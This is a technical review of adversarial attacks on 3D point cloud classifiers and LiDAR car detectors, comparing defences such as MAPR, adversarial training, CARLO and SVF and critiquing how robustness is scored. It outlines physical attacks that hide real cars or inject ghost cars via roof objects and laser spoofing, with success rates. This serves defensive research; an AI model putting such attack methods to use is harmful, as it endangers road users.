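Alonso and colleagues tested five classifiers (PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN, CurveNet and PointMLP) under eight attacks. These include 20-step PGD with an L2 and an L∞ limit, the deletion or addition of 100 points, a single-step attack, a transferred version of PGD, and an attack that preserves local shape. They don't state how far the attacks could move the points, so their results can't be compared directly with those for PGD-200 at 0.05.

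Their adversarial training used 20-step PGD with an L2 limit of 0.05 and gave equal weight to clean and attacked objects. If the limit applies to the cloud as a whole, each point could move by only about 0.001 on average, so the attacks used in training were very weak. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over the five classifiers and eight attacks. The ScanObjectNN results are for the dataset's hardest variant.

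| Test | No defence | Adversarial training | MAPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | 47.0 | 57.5 | 67.1 |
| ModelNet40, with SOR | 67.6 | 73.6 | 76.8 |
| ScanObjectNN | 25.9 | 31.6 | 34.8 |
| ScanObjectNN, with SOR | 39.0 | 42.7 | 41.9 |

MAPR's reported gains of 20.02 and 8.83 points over undefended models were measured without the SOR filter. An ordinary classifier with SOR did slightly better than MAPR alone on ModelNet40 and clearly better on ScanObjectNN's real scans. With the filter, MAPR scored 3.2 points higher than adversarial training on ModelNet40 but 0.8 points lower on ScanObjectNN. On PointNet, MAPR with SOR averaged 31.3% on ScanObjectNN, compared with 33.8% for an ordinary PointNet with the same filter.

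Without SOR, the results also differed widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On ModelNet40 with CurveNet, MAPR averaged 74.1% accuracy and adversarial training 71.5%, but adversarial training was more accurate under seven of the eight attacks. MAPR's average was higher only because of the attack that adds points, where it kept 42.3% accuracy and adversarial training 2.2%. On the real scans, neither method resisted PGD with an L∞ limit. Depending on the classifier, MAPR kept 6% to 26% accuracy and adversarial training 0.6% to 28%.

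The extra features and the consistency loss work much better together than separately. On ModelNet40, the features alone raised the average by 0.1 points and the consistency loss alone by 6.8, compared with 20.0 for the full method. A plausible reason is that averaging over neighbours cancels much of the jitter, and the consistency loss teaches the network to rely on the averaged coordinates. The protection should then be weaker against HiT, which moves neighbouring points together, but HiT isn't among the eight attacks. (The ScanObjectNN results for DGCNN with the features alone match the undefended model's to the second decimal in every column, which looks like a copying error.)

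Some of the PGD scores may overstate MAPR's robustness. A transferred attack normally does less damage than a direct one. On ModelNet40, undefended DGCNN and PointMLP had accuracies of 39.2% and 21.6% under the transferred attack, compared with 7.5% and 10.8% under direct L∞ PGD. With MAPR, the transferred attack did more damage than the direct one on all five models. The direct attack still did more damage to DGCNN and PointMLP with adversarial training, or with MAPR on the real scans. Misleading gradients could explain the reversal, since MAPR's extra features depend on a choice of nearest neighbours that has no usable gradient, but the transferred attack may simply have had a larger budget. A query-based attack would help settle the matter, but Alonso and colleagues do not report one.

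Neither paper tests its method together with adversarial training, although nothing in either design prevents it. TRADES, as Su and colleagues describe it, adds to the usual loss a penalty on the KL divergence between the predictions for a clean input and an attacked one. MAPR would need only a small change to get almost the same loss, with the extra features added: replacing its random jitter with a PGD perturbation. This would lose much of the time MAPR saves, since MAPR as it stands takes 2 to 2.5 times as long as ordinary training and about half as long as the adversarial training in the comparison.

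## Defending LiDAR object detectors in driving

The defences described so far protect classifiers, which label a single object from its points. A self-driving car needs a detector, which finds the objects in a whole scene. It outputs a list of 3D boxes, each with a class, position, size, heading and confidence score.

An attacker can therefore make a detector miss a real car or report one that doesn't exist. A false detection can cause sudden braking, but *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) describes hiding a real object as more dangerous because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision.

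### What the attacker can change

A LiDAR sensor fires laser pulses in fixed directions and times the echoes. An echo that returns after t seconds came from a surface c · t/2 away, where c is the speed of light, so a 40-nanosecond delay means the surface is 6 metres away. Each pulse normally gives one point, on the nearest surface in its path. A car just ahead may return 2,000 points, while a distant or half-hidden one returns a few dozen.

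In most of the classifier tests, attackers could shift any point in any direction. On the road, they can only change what the sensor measures, either by placing a physical object in the scene or by shining a laser at the sensor to add false echoes or mask real ones. These attacks are limited by the size of the object, or by how many points the laser can control and across how wide an angle, so a bound such as 0.05 per coordinate does not fit either of them.

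Tests usually count a car as found if the predicted box and the true one have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.7. IoU is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. For a car 4.5 metres long, a box of the right size that sits 0.8 metres too far forward just fails. Average precision (AP) summarises ordinary accuracy over all confidence thresholds. Attack success is the share of attempts that hide a car or create a ghost.

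Rain, sensor noise and missing beams also cause errors. KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C add such disturbances to three driving datasets, but *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) notes that these benchmarks don't measure resistance to attack. Unlike bad weather, an attacker can single out the car that matters most.

### Hiding a car with an object on its roof

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, designed an object that can hide many different cars from a given detector. They put it on the roof because other vehicles rarely block the sensor's view of it there, and because real cars carry furniture and canoes. The object starts as a sphere with 162 corner points and can grow to about 1.4 metres wide and 1 metre tall. The attack works as follows:

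1. Fit a car model to the target's points to locate the roof.
2. Place the object there and compute where the sensor's rays would hit it.
3. Add these points to the scan and run the detector.
4. Change the object's shape to lower the detector's confidence, and repeat.

The loss to minimise is

L_adv = − Σ IoU(y*, y) · log(1 − s)

where y* is the car's true box and s is the confidence of a predicted box y. The sum covers every box whose confidence and overlap with the true one both exceed 0.1. A box with an overlap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 contributes 1.84 to the loss, and lowering its confidence to 0.2 cuts this to 0.18. The attack has to suppress all these boxes, since a single survivor can reveal the car. A second term keeps the object's surface smooth.

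Tu and colleagues optimised one shape for each detector over thousands of cars in KITTI, a driving dataset. Some detectors first convert the points into a grid of occupied and empty cells, which blocks the gradient. They attacked these detectors with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most damaging of 16 shapes and breeds new ones from the rest. On a detector that allowed both methods, the genetic algorithm did about as well as gradient-based optimisation.

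The shape made for PIXOR, a grid-based detector, hid 77.3% of the cars that PIXOR had found without it. The same shape hid only 8.2% from PointPillars, which groups points into vertical columns, and 20.1% from PointRCNN, which proposes a box from every point. A shape made for PointPillars hid 57.5% of cars from it, and one made for PointRCNN hid 32.3%. A car close to the sensor returns so many points that the attack could almost never suppress all of PointRCNN's proposals.

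They then retrained PIXOR in two ways. The simpler one puts a random shape on one car in every training scene. The other is a low-compute form of adversarial training, which improves the attacking shape by one step for each model update and restarts from a random shape every 30 steps. For the test, they optimised new shapes against each retrained model, so the attack took the defence into account. The table gives attack success and AP in percent.

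| Training | Free shape | Altered couch | Altered canoe | AP without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3 | 68.6 | 59.5 | 74.37 |
| Random shapes | 14.4 | 12.4 | 19.6 | 74.92 |
| Adversarial training | 10.8 | 5.6 | 18.7 | 73.97 |

The attack could move each corner point of the couch and the canoe by at most 3 centimetres. An unaltered couch hid 23.3% of cars from the original model, so this weakness matters even without an attacker.

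Training with random shapes reduced the success of the free shape by 62.9 percentage points, compared with 66.5 for adversarial training. PIXOR's original training data probably included very few loaded roofs, so almost any examples of them helped. Neither method lowered AP by more than half a point. But Tu and colleagues tested the defences only on PIXOR and only against objects on roofs. PIXOR's grid blocks gradients, so the attack presumably relied on the genetic algorithm again, and a better search might find shapes that succeed more often.

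### Injecting a car that is not there

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, studied the opposite attack, which aims to create a fake car 5 to 8 metres ahead. A light sensor picks up the LiDAR's pulses, and a laser sends back a false echo after a short delay that determines how far away the false point appears. Their equipment could inject up to 200 points within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees. A real car at that distance returns about 2,000 points and spans about 15 degrees.

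*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) had introduced Adv-LiDAR, a white-box attack that fooled Baidu's Apollo 2.5 driving software with only 60 points. Sun and colleagues suspected that detectors ignore occlusion. A car behind a van may return only a few dozen points, so a detector learns to accept that few as a car. To test this, they took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and moved them to open space just ahead of the sensor. Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN still detected every car. They also detected all 100 cars whose points had been moved there from more than 30 metres away.

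An attacker can therefore copy the points of a half-hidden car without knowing anything about the detector. With more than 60 points, this attack succeeded over 80% of the time on all three detectors. Most of these tests inserted the points digitally, but two sets of points recorded from a real laser succeeded 75% to 98% of the time, depending on the detector.

Sun and colleagues inserted two 60-point fake cars into every training scene, but this only cut attack success from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. AP on KITTI's "hard" cars, many of them heavily occluded, fell by more than 10%. This was a weak form of adversarial training because the team hadn't optimised the fakes against the model. Stronger examples might not help much, though, because the points of a fake car can be identical to those of a real car behind a van. A detector that learns to reject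 the fake may also reject the real car. Adversarial objects on a car's roof don't create this conflict, because the detector should still report the car whatever it is carrying.

### CARLO: checking whether a detected car is solid

CARLO, the first of two defences by Sun and colleagues, checks every box that the detector reports. It relies on the fact that a real car blocks laser pulses, and uses two ratios:

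f = free cells inside the box / all cells inside the box

g = points behind the box / all points in the same line of sight

A cell is a 25-centimetre cube of space, and it counts as free if a pulse passed through it. Suppose 400 pulses head towards the box around a detected car. If the car is real, perhaps 380 stop at its surface and 20 get through, so g, the fraction of pulses that get through, is 0.05. If the car consists of 60 false points, the other 340 pulses may land on whatever is behind it, and g is 0.85.

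Computing g takes about 5 milliseconds per box, and computing f takes about 100. CARLO therefore uses g to decide the clear cases and computes f only for the rest, which takes an average of 8.5 milliseconds per car. CARLO cut the attack's mean success rate from about 80% to 5.5%, and the rate stayed below 9.5% even with 200 false points.

### SVF: adding the sensor's own view

The second defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the detector itself. It arranges the points in a grid as seen from the sensor:

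column = arctan(y/x) / Δθ, row = arctan(z/√(x² + y²)) / Δφ

Here Δθ and Δφ are the horizontal and vertical angles between neighbouring pulses. In this view, a half-hidden car appears next to the object that hides it, while the points of a fake car are scattered among background points. One network uses the view to estimate the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle. An ordinary detector then takes the 3D points and these probabilities as input.

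SVF cut mean attack success to 2.3%. Two older designs that also included the front view were as easy to fool as PointPillars because they relied mainly on their other view. The table shows how much each defence reduces AP (%) on KITTI cars when there is no attack.

| Detector and difficulty | Original | With CARLO | With SVF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, moderate | 76.87 | 78.60 | 74.12 |
| PointPillars, hard | 72.09 | 73.55 | 70.19 |
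| PointRCNN, moderate | 78.58 | 78.61 | 76.56 |
| PointRCNN, hard | 77.64 | 77.63 | 74.81 |

CARLO caused almost no loss of AP, and on PointPillars it raised AP by removing ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed detected as a vehicle. About 0.5% of the boxes it rejected were real cars, all at least 40 metres away. SVF lowered AP by 1.9 to 2.8 points.

Sun and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks. Against CARLO, they tried to make the detector draw a smaller box around the false points, leaving less empty space inside it. Against SVF, they tried to raise the vehicle probabilities. Neither attack worked, but both could only turn and move the fake car as a whole. An attacker who could rearrange individual points would have many more options, so these tests provide little evidence of how well the defences would withstand a determined opponent.

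### Stronger lasers and newer detectors

Sun and colleagues conceded that a fake car of around 1,500 points would be impossible to tell from a real one. Zhang and colleagues report that later equipment can inject up to 4,200 points by laser and up to 16,000 by electromagnetic interference. If the false points cover the whole visible side of the fake car, few pulses appear to pass through it, and both of CARLO's ratios look normal.

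CARLO also can't help when the attack removes a car, because it only checks boxes that the detector has reported. The attack in *You Can't See Me* (2022) places false echoes below the sensor's minimum range, and the genuine echoes disappear from the scan. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues fire rapid pulses only while the sensor is scanning the target. When aimed at a sector 20 degrees wide, the pulses can remove every point on a car.

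Zhang and colleagues simulated both kinds of attack on real driving scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, using removal rates that Sato and colleagues had measured. The fake cars were copies of real ones, placed 15 to 20 metres ahead. The table gives AP (averaged over object classes) and attack success in percent for four of the nine detectors. The ghost stays at one place on the road and has 500 to 1,000 points.

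| Detector | Input | AP without attack | Ghost car | Removal, 20° | Removal, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | One scan | 65.7 | 32 | 100 | 77 |
| LoGoNet | One scan and camera images | 68.6 | 37 | 100 | 68 |
| MSF-8f | Eight scans | 74.4 | 54 | 99 | 54 |
| PTT | 32 scans | 74.9 | 50 | 99 | 50 |

The rates for ghost cars are lower than the 80% from 2020, but the studies counted success differently, so the drop doesn't show that newer detectors are safer. Zhang and colleagues counted a success only if the detector's box overlapped the ghost's by at least 0.7, whereas Sun and colleagues accepted any confident detection at the target location. The removal rates may be too high, since they can include cars that the detector would have missed without the attack.

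Detectors with higher AP coped better with removal attacks but reported more ghost objects. Sun and colleagues had similarly found that their attack became more successful as a model's AP improved during training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a common training technique that copies cars from other scenes into each training scan, often without regard for occlusion. This may teach a detector to accept the kind of object a spoofer injects.

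Their evidence for this is indirect. They gave one detector a memory of which parts of the scene should be occupied. Removal attacks then succeeded about 2 percentage points less often and ghost-car attacks 2.4 points more often, each averaged over six settings. Training the same detector with and without the copied cars would be a more direct test.

Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compared two recent detectors with two older ones, mostly under white-box attacks that edit the points directly. When computing success rates, they excluded objects that the detector had missed before the attack. On the nuScenes dataset, shifting points cut CenterPoint's AP for cars by 65.5% and PointPillars' by 10.0%, whereas adding points cut CenterPoint's by 3.9% and PointPillars' by 85.4%. A defence tested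 against one of these attacks may therefore be useless against the other.

Chandorkar and colleagues recommend adding adversarial examples to the training data, but their main experiments don't test this. They also conclude from a single attack that barely lowered AP that detectors resist black-box attacks well. The ATLAS results contradict that conclusion, since spoofing requires no knowledge of the model.

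### Adding cameras or radar

LoGoNet, the only one of the nine detectors that combines LiDAR with cameras, gained little protection from the camera images. They should make spoofing harder, because a laser aimed at the LiDAR doesn't add a car to the image or remove one. But LoGoNet detected slightly more ghosts than CenterPoint, and it missed every target when the attack removed all the points, even though the attacks changed only the LiDAR data.

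LoGoNet probably depends on LiDAR to propose boxes and uses the images mainly to refine them. The strict overlap rule may also hide some benefit, since an image-based estimate that is a metre off counts as a miss even if it would be enough to make the car brake. A system that can detect obstacles from the camera alone might do better, but it would also be exposed to attacks on the camera.

A second sensor offers little protection if the system relies mainly on the one under attack. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, found this problem in five systems that combine cameras with radar. Moderate changes to the camera images severely degraded detection, while changes to the radar data did much less damage.

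### Defences in the sensor

Some newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses and accept only echoes that match this pattern, called a fingerprint. An attacker who can't predict the pattern will find it hard to inject a convincing fake car. But a flood of pulses can still hide a real object by masking its echo, even if the sensor rejects false echoes. According to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), adaptive versions of this flooding attack still work against timing fingerprints.

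That paper proposes a sensor chip with two kinds of fingerprint. It assumes the attacker may know how the defence is built but can't predict the random settings chosen for each shot. This assumption is a sounder basis than the static tests of many purification methods.

PULSAR-Net, from *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), is instead designed to recover the missing points. It uses the full waveform, a record of the received light over time, which may still contain traces of the real echo. Its tests measure how well detectors work on the rebuilt scans. IF-Defense also rebuilds damaged shapes, but it uses only the surviving points.

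Fingerprints can't stop attacks that use no laser. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues place materials that LiDAR measures poorly in the scene, which creates gaps resembling the shadows of objects. They optimise the position and size of these gaps to mislead the detector, and also propose a defence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested another defence in simulation and in real environments, and report high detection rates and little delay.

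### Distillation for detectors

Gu and colleagues suggest extending MRPD to detection, but no published study appears to have tested cross-modal distillation as a defence against adversarial attacks on detectors. Existing work uses it to improve accuracy on unattacked inputs. In *Hyperbolic Distillation* (2026), for example, an image network guides the features of a LiDAR network, while *X³KD* (2023) uses a LiDAR teacher to train a camera-based student. The "adversarial training" in *X³KD* is a step in the distillation, not training on attacked inputs.

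MRPD's results for classifiers may not apply to detectors, because its student learns to match one feature vector per object, while a detector has to find the object first. Distillation might help against attacks that place an object on a car's roof, since most of the car's points remain. It can't recover a car whose points are all missing, because the LiDAR student runs without the image teacher.

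## Why papers report different scores for adversarial training

Most papers on newer defences compare them with adversarial training, so a low score for adversarial training can make an ordinary defence look strong. On ModelNet40, the published scores for adversarial training range from 16.1% to 76.1%, and one paper reports a lower score with adversarial training than with no defence. The models, training recipes and attacks differ between papers, but the most important difference is probably whether the attack targeted the adversarially trained model or another one.

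### Four baselines side by side

"Not stated" in the table means neither the paper nor its appendix gives the setting. The last two columns give accuracy under attack in percent.

| Source | Model and points | Training attack | Training steps and budget | Test attacks | Scoring rule | No defence | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *3D-ANC* | PointNet, 2,048 | IFGM, mixed with clean objects | Not stated | IFGM, Perturb, Add, Drop, AdvPC | Mean of 5 | 39.5 | 25.3 |
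| Jung and colleagues | PointNet, 1,024 | PGD, mixed with clean objects | Not in the main text | The same 5, plus Cluster, KNN, PGD, HiT, SI, GeoA3 | Mean of 11 | 6.0 | 76.1 |
| Gu and colleagues | Unnamed 3D encoder matched to CLIP, 1,024 | Not stated | Not stated | PGD, Perturb, KNN, two adding attacks, AOF, Drop, AdvPC | Mean of 8 | 21.1 | 65.9 |
| Sun and colleagues (2020) | PointNet without alignment networks, 1,024 | PGD | 7 steps, 0.05 per coordinate | PGD, 200 steps, 0.05 per coordinate | One attack | 1.3 | 16.1 |

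Only Sun and colleagues give the full training recipe, and only their score is not an average. An average changes with the choice of attacks, even within one paper. In *3D-ANC*, adversarial training averages 25.3% over the five attacks in the table, 11.6% over four shape-aware attacks, and 19.2% over all nine.

The papers also differ in how accurate the adversarially trained baseline was on clean objects. It scored 85.9% in Jung and colleagues' tests, 89.95% in Gu and colleagues' and 80.5% in Sun and colleagues'. *3D-ANC* gives clean accuracy only for the undefended models and its own method, so readers can't tell whether adversarial training failed to protect the model or made it worse at recognising objects in general.

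In Gu and colleagues' tests, the undefended model recognised the ModelNet40 classes poorly, so part of the 44.8-point gain under attack probably came from learning those classes.

### The same attacks on the same architecture

*3D-ANC* and Jung and colleagues both tested PointNet, with nine attacks in common. Over those nine, adversarial training averages 19.2% in the first paper and 74.6% in the second. This 55-point gap is larger than the gap between the papers' headline scores, so the choice of attacks to average doesn't explain why the headline scores differ.

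The next table compares four of these attacks and adds results from Wu and colleagues, who tested IF-Defense. They trained PointNet on Perturb, then attacked the trained model with full knowledge of it. "AT" stands for adversarial training.

| Attack | *3D-ANC*, no defence | *3D-ANC*, AT | Jung, no defence | Jung, AT | Wu, no defence | Wu, AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb | 64.4 | 48.1 | 0.0 | 86.0 | 0.0 | 25.4 |
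| KNN | 30.2 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 68.4 | 8.5 | 19.2 |
| AdvPC | 17.6 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 76.2 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Drop | 65.0 | 36.3 | 36.1 | 59.1 | 40.2 | 49.0 |
| Average | 44.3 | 23.5 | 10.2 | 72.4 | 12.2 | 26.5 |

Undefended PointNet scored about equally badly in Jung and colleagues' and Wu and colleagues' tests, but with adversarial training, its average scores in the two sets of tests were 46 points apart.

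### Attack strength and the number of points

Stronger attacks in *3D-ANC* are unlikely to explain the difference alone, because eight of the nine shared attacks did less damage to the undefended PointNet there than in Jung and colleagues' tests. The exception is IFGM, which reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 1.6% in *3D-ANC* and 12.5% in Jung and colleagues' tests.

Perturb's settings help explain why it was so mild. *3D-ANC* lists 200 steps and a single weight of 0.5 for the distance penalty, with no search for a better weight for each object.

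The number of points also affects an attack's strength. Deleting 200 points removes about 20% of a cloud with 1,024 points but only 10% of one with 2,048. If an attack has a fixed total Euclidean length, doubling the number of points cuts the average movement of each to about 71% of its previous value, whereas a limit on each coordinate doesn't depend on the number of points. Both effects make attacks on larger clouds milder, so they may explain the higher undefended scores in *3D-ANC*, but not the lower scores for adversarial training.

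### Single-step and iterative training examples

Training on weak adversarial examples can produce a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues trained PointNet on single-step examples, but this barely reduced its errors under a ten-step attack that limited each point's movement. *3D-ANC* cites their method for its baseline but generates the examples with IFGM, which normally takes several steps. Its tests ran IFGM for 100 steps of 0.02 with a limit of 0.5, but the paper doesn't report whether training used the same settings.

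If it did, and the limit applied to each coordinate, points in the training examples could move ten times as far as in those of Sun and colleagues. A shift of 0.5 is a quarter of the coordinate range, so some of the training shapes may have been hard to recognise. If the limit applied to the whole cloud, the perturbations were very mild. The paper leaves out this detail, which could substantially change the effect on the baseline.

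The number of steps probably matters less once training is iterative, at least for a PointNet with max pooling. Increasing the steps from seven to 20 added only 2.4 points in Sun and colleagues' tests.

### Whether the attack targeted the trained model

An adversarially trained PointNet has different weights from an ordinary one, so examples made to fool the ordinary model may not fool it. Jung and colleagues' tests were probably static, meaning they reused such examples, and their PGD results support this. The attack reduced an undefended PointNet's accuracy to 11.7%, but the adversarially trained one scored 85.8%, almost the same as on clean objects. When Sun and colleagues attacked their PGD-trained PointNet directly, its accuracy fell to 16.1%.

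*Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* shows how easily adversarial examples made for one model can fail against another. Ji and colleagues attacked one PointNet and tested the resulting examples on a second, undefended PointNet trained with different settings. The table compares this second model with Jung and colleagues' adversarially trained PointNet.

| Attack | Undefended PointNet, transferred examples | Adversarially trained PointNet |
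|---|---|---|
| Perturb | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| AdvPC | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| Drop | 59.6 | 59.1 |
| KNN | 45.1 | 68.4 |
| SI | 31.4 | 77.1 |

The attack settings differed, so the close match in the first three rows is partly a coincidence. Still, an ordinary PointNet can score 76% under AdvPC when the attack targets a different model, so that score need not come from adversarial training. The adversarially trained PointNet did much better under KNN and SI, where the training may have helped.

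*3D-ANC* doesn't say whether the team reran the attacks on each defended model, but the results suggest it did for adversarial training. Under SI, the adversarially trained PointNet scored only 4.6%, far below the undefended model's 18.7%. Examples made for another model would be unlikely to do so much damage, since the trained model could still recognise objects and classified 48.1% of them correctly under Perturb.

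This is probably the main reason adversarial training scores 4.9% under AdvPC in *3D-ANC* and 76.2% in Jung and colleagues' tests. It scored 12.4% under Wu and colleagues' direct attack, much closer to the lower score. Attacking the same trained model both ways would settle the question, but none of the papers did this.

The use of a direct attack doesn't fully explain the trained model's 36.3% under Drop in *3D-ANC*. Wu and colleagues also deleted 200 points in a direct attack, and their trained PointNet scored 49.0%. Drop was probably milder in *3D-ANC*, since the undefended model scored 65.0% there and 40.2% in Wu and colleagues' test, yet the trained model in *3D-ANC* did worse. Adversarial training also improved accuracy under Drop in every other paper compared here. The fine-tuning in *3D-ANC* therefore probably harmed the model. The paper doesn't report the trained model's clean accuracy,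 which would help to show by how much.

Gu and colleagues' 65.9% is hard to place, because their model has a different architecture and their tests were probably static or too weak.

### How an average can reverse a ranking

Suppose we test two defences on the same ten objects with three attacks. Defence A misclassifies object 1 under the first two attacks and objects 1 to 8 under the third. Defence B misclassifies objects 1 to 4 under the first two attacks and objects 3 to 7 under the third.

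| Defence | First attack | Second attack | Third attack | Average | Strongest attack | Correct under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 20% | 67% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 50% | 57% | 50% | 30% |

A has the higher average, but an attacker who can choose the method would do more damage to A than to B. Adding two more attacks as weak as the first would raise A's average to 76% and B's to 58%. This would widen A's lead from 10 points to 18 without making either defence safer.

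The last column gives the strictest score because the attacker can choose the best attack for each object. B gets 50% against its strongest attack, but two of the five objects that survive it fail under the other attacks, so only objects 8, 9 and 10 survive all three.

Averages are still useful if the defender knows how often each attack will occur. A plain average gives the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks from the list at random with equal chances, but an attacker trying to make the model fail is unlikely to choose this way.

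The same reversal occurs in real results. In a 2020 study, Sun and colleagues tested adversarially trained PointNets with three white-box attacks and three query-based attacks, all with a limit of 0.05. Averaged over the six attacks, max pooling scores 51.7% and sum pooling 49.3%. Under the strongest attack, however, max pooling scores 23.5% and sum pooling 33.5%. Max pooling has the higher average largely because it scores 72.8% under the single-step attack, where sum pooling scores 44.4%.

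On ScanObjectNN with PointNet, Jung and colleagues report an average of 76.1% for APC and 72.9% for adversarial training. APC's lowest score was 59.9%, under the Drop attack, while adversarial training's was 62.0%, under AdvPC. These scores probably come from static tests, so they don't show which defence is safer against an attacker who knows about it.

Ji and colleagues' benchmark includes many weak attacks, which would raise a defence's average score across attacks. Across the benchmark's defences and classifiers, PGD succeeded 51.8% of the time, while AdvPC, Add, IFGM and Perturb succeeded between 12.5% and 15.8% of the time. These four are more than a third of the eleven attacks in the average.

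The published tables don't show what share of objects a model classifies correctly under every attack, but that share can't exceed the model's lowest score under any single attack. For adversarial training, this upper limit is 51.6% in Jung and colleagues' tests, 32.6% in Gu and colleagues' white-box tests and 4.6% in *3D-ANC*. (The *3D-ANC* figure excludes the 1.3% score under GeoA3, which the team tested on only 800 objects.) Changing the scoring rule is therefore not enough to make the baselines agree, because their training and attacks must also be comparable.

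### What a fair comparison would require

Ji and colleagues complained that studies use different datasets, budgets and assumptions about the attacker. Their benchmark fixes much of this, but it uses adversarial examples transferred from other models, so it can't measure how a defence performs when attacked directly.

A fuller comparison would use the same backbone, number of points and initial weights for every defence. If one method uses a pre-trained 3D encoder, adversarial training should use it too, and be free to update as many of the encoder's weights as it needs. Testing both PointNet and DGCNN would be useful because DGCNN's nearest-neighbour layers can give gradient-based attacks misleading gradients. Every result should include clean accuracy.

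Each method should also get the same amount of tuning. ModelNet40's standard split has no separate validation set, so researchers could set aside about 1,000 of its 9,843 training objects and use them to choose every method's settings. Gu and colleagues tuned MRPD's prompt sizes but describe no similar search for the adversarial training baseline.

Forward and backward passes are a fairer measure of training compute than epochs, since an epoch of PGD-7 takes about eight times as many passes as an ordinary epoch. If a defence needs a diffusion model or a second network, its total should include the compute used to train that network, unless every method can use the same pre-trained one. Extra inference time per object belongs in a separate column.

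Researchers should give all methods that train on attacked objects the same attacks and budgets, and report accuracy on these seen attacks separately from accuracy on unseen ones. If a model trains on either IFGM or PGD, the other shouldn't count as unseen, because both follow the loss gradient in small steps. Separating seen from unseen attacks cut APC's lead over adversarial training on PointNet by more than half.

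Every defence then needs its own adaptive attack, which covers any filter or rebuilding step and averages over any randomness. Adversarial training needs gradient-free attacks as well, particularly on models such as DGCNN. Three checks can reveal an attack that isn't working properly:

- Transferred examples should not do more damage than a direct attack with the same budget.
- Accuracy should stop falling as the number of steps grows, and it should not rise.
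- Accuracy should approach zero when the attacker can move the points almost anywhere.

Static results can go in a separate column.

For the main score, an object should count as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack:

robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ minₐ correct(i, a)

Here N is the number of objects, and correct(i, a) is 1 if the model classifies object i correctly under attack a and 0 otherwise. The "attacks" should include the clean input, so that an object the model already misclassifies can't count as correct. Adding a weak attack can never raise this score. Computing the score also doesn't require running every attack on every object, because once one attack fools the model on an object, the others can skip it. If the first attack leaves 40% of the objects correctly classified, the second has to run only on those.

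A defence's score depends on how much the attacker may change the point cloud. Shifting a point by 0.05 and deleting 200 points can't be measured in the same unit, so shifting, adding and deleting each need a separate limit and a separate score before a combined score is given. Testing several limits would show whether one defence is better at all of them or only at the one chosen.

Measuring a small difference in accuracy reliably takes enough test objects and more than one training run. With all 2,468 test objects, the sampling error is about two percentage points either way when accuracy is near 50%. The error is several times as large with a small sample, like the one in PointDP's adaptive test. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether a lead of two or three points comes from the defence or from chance variation between runs.
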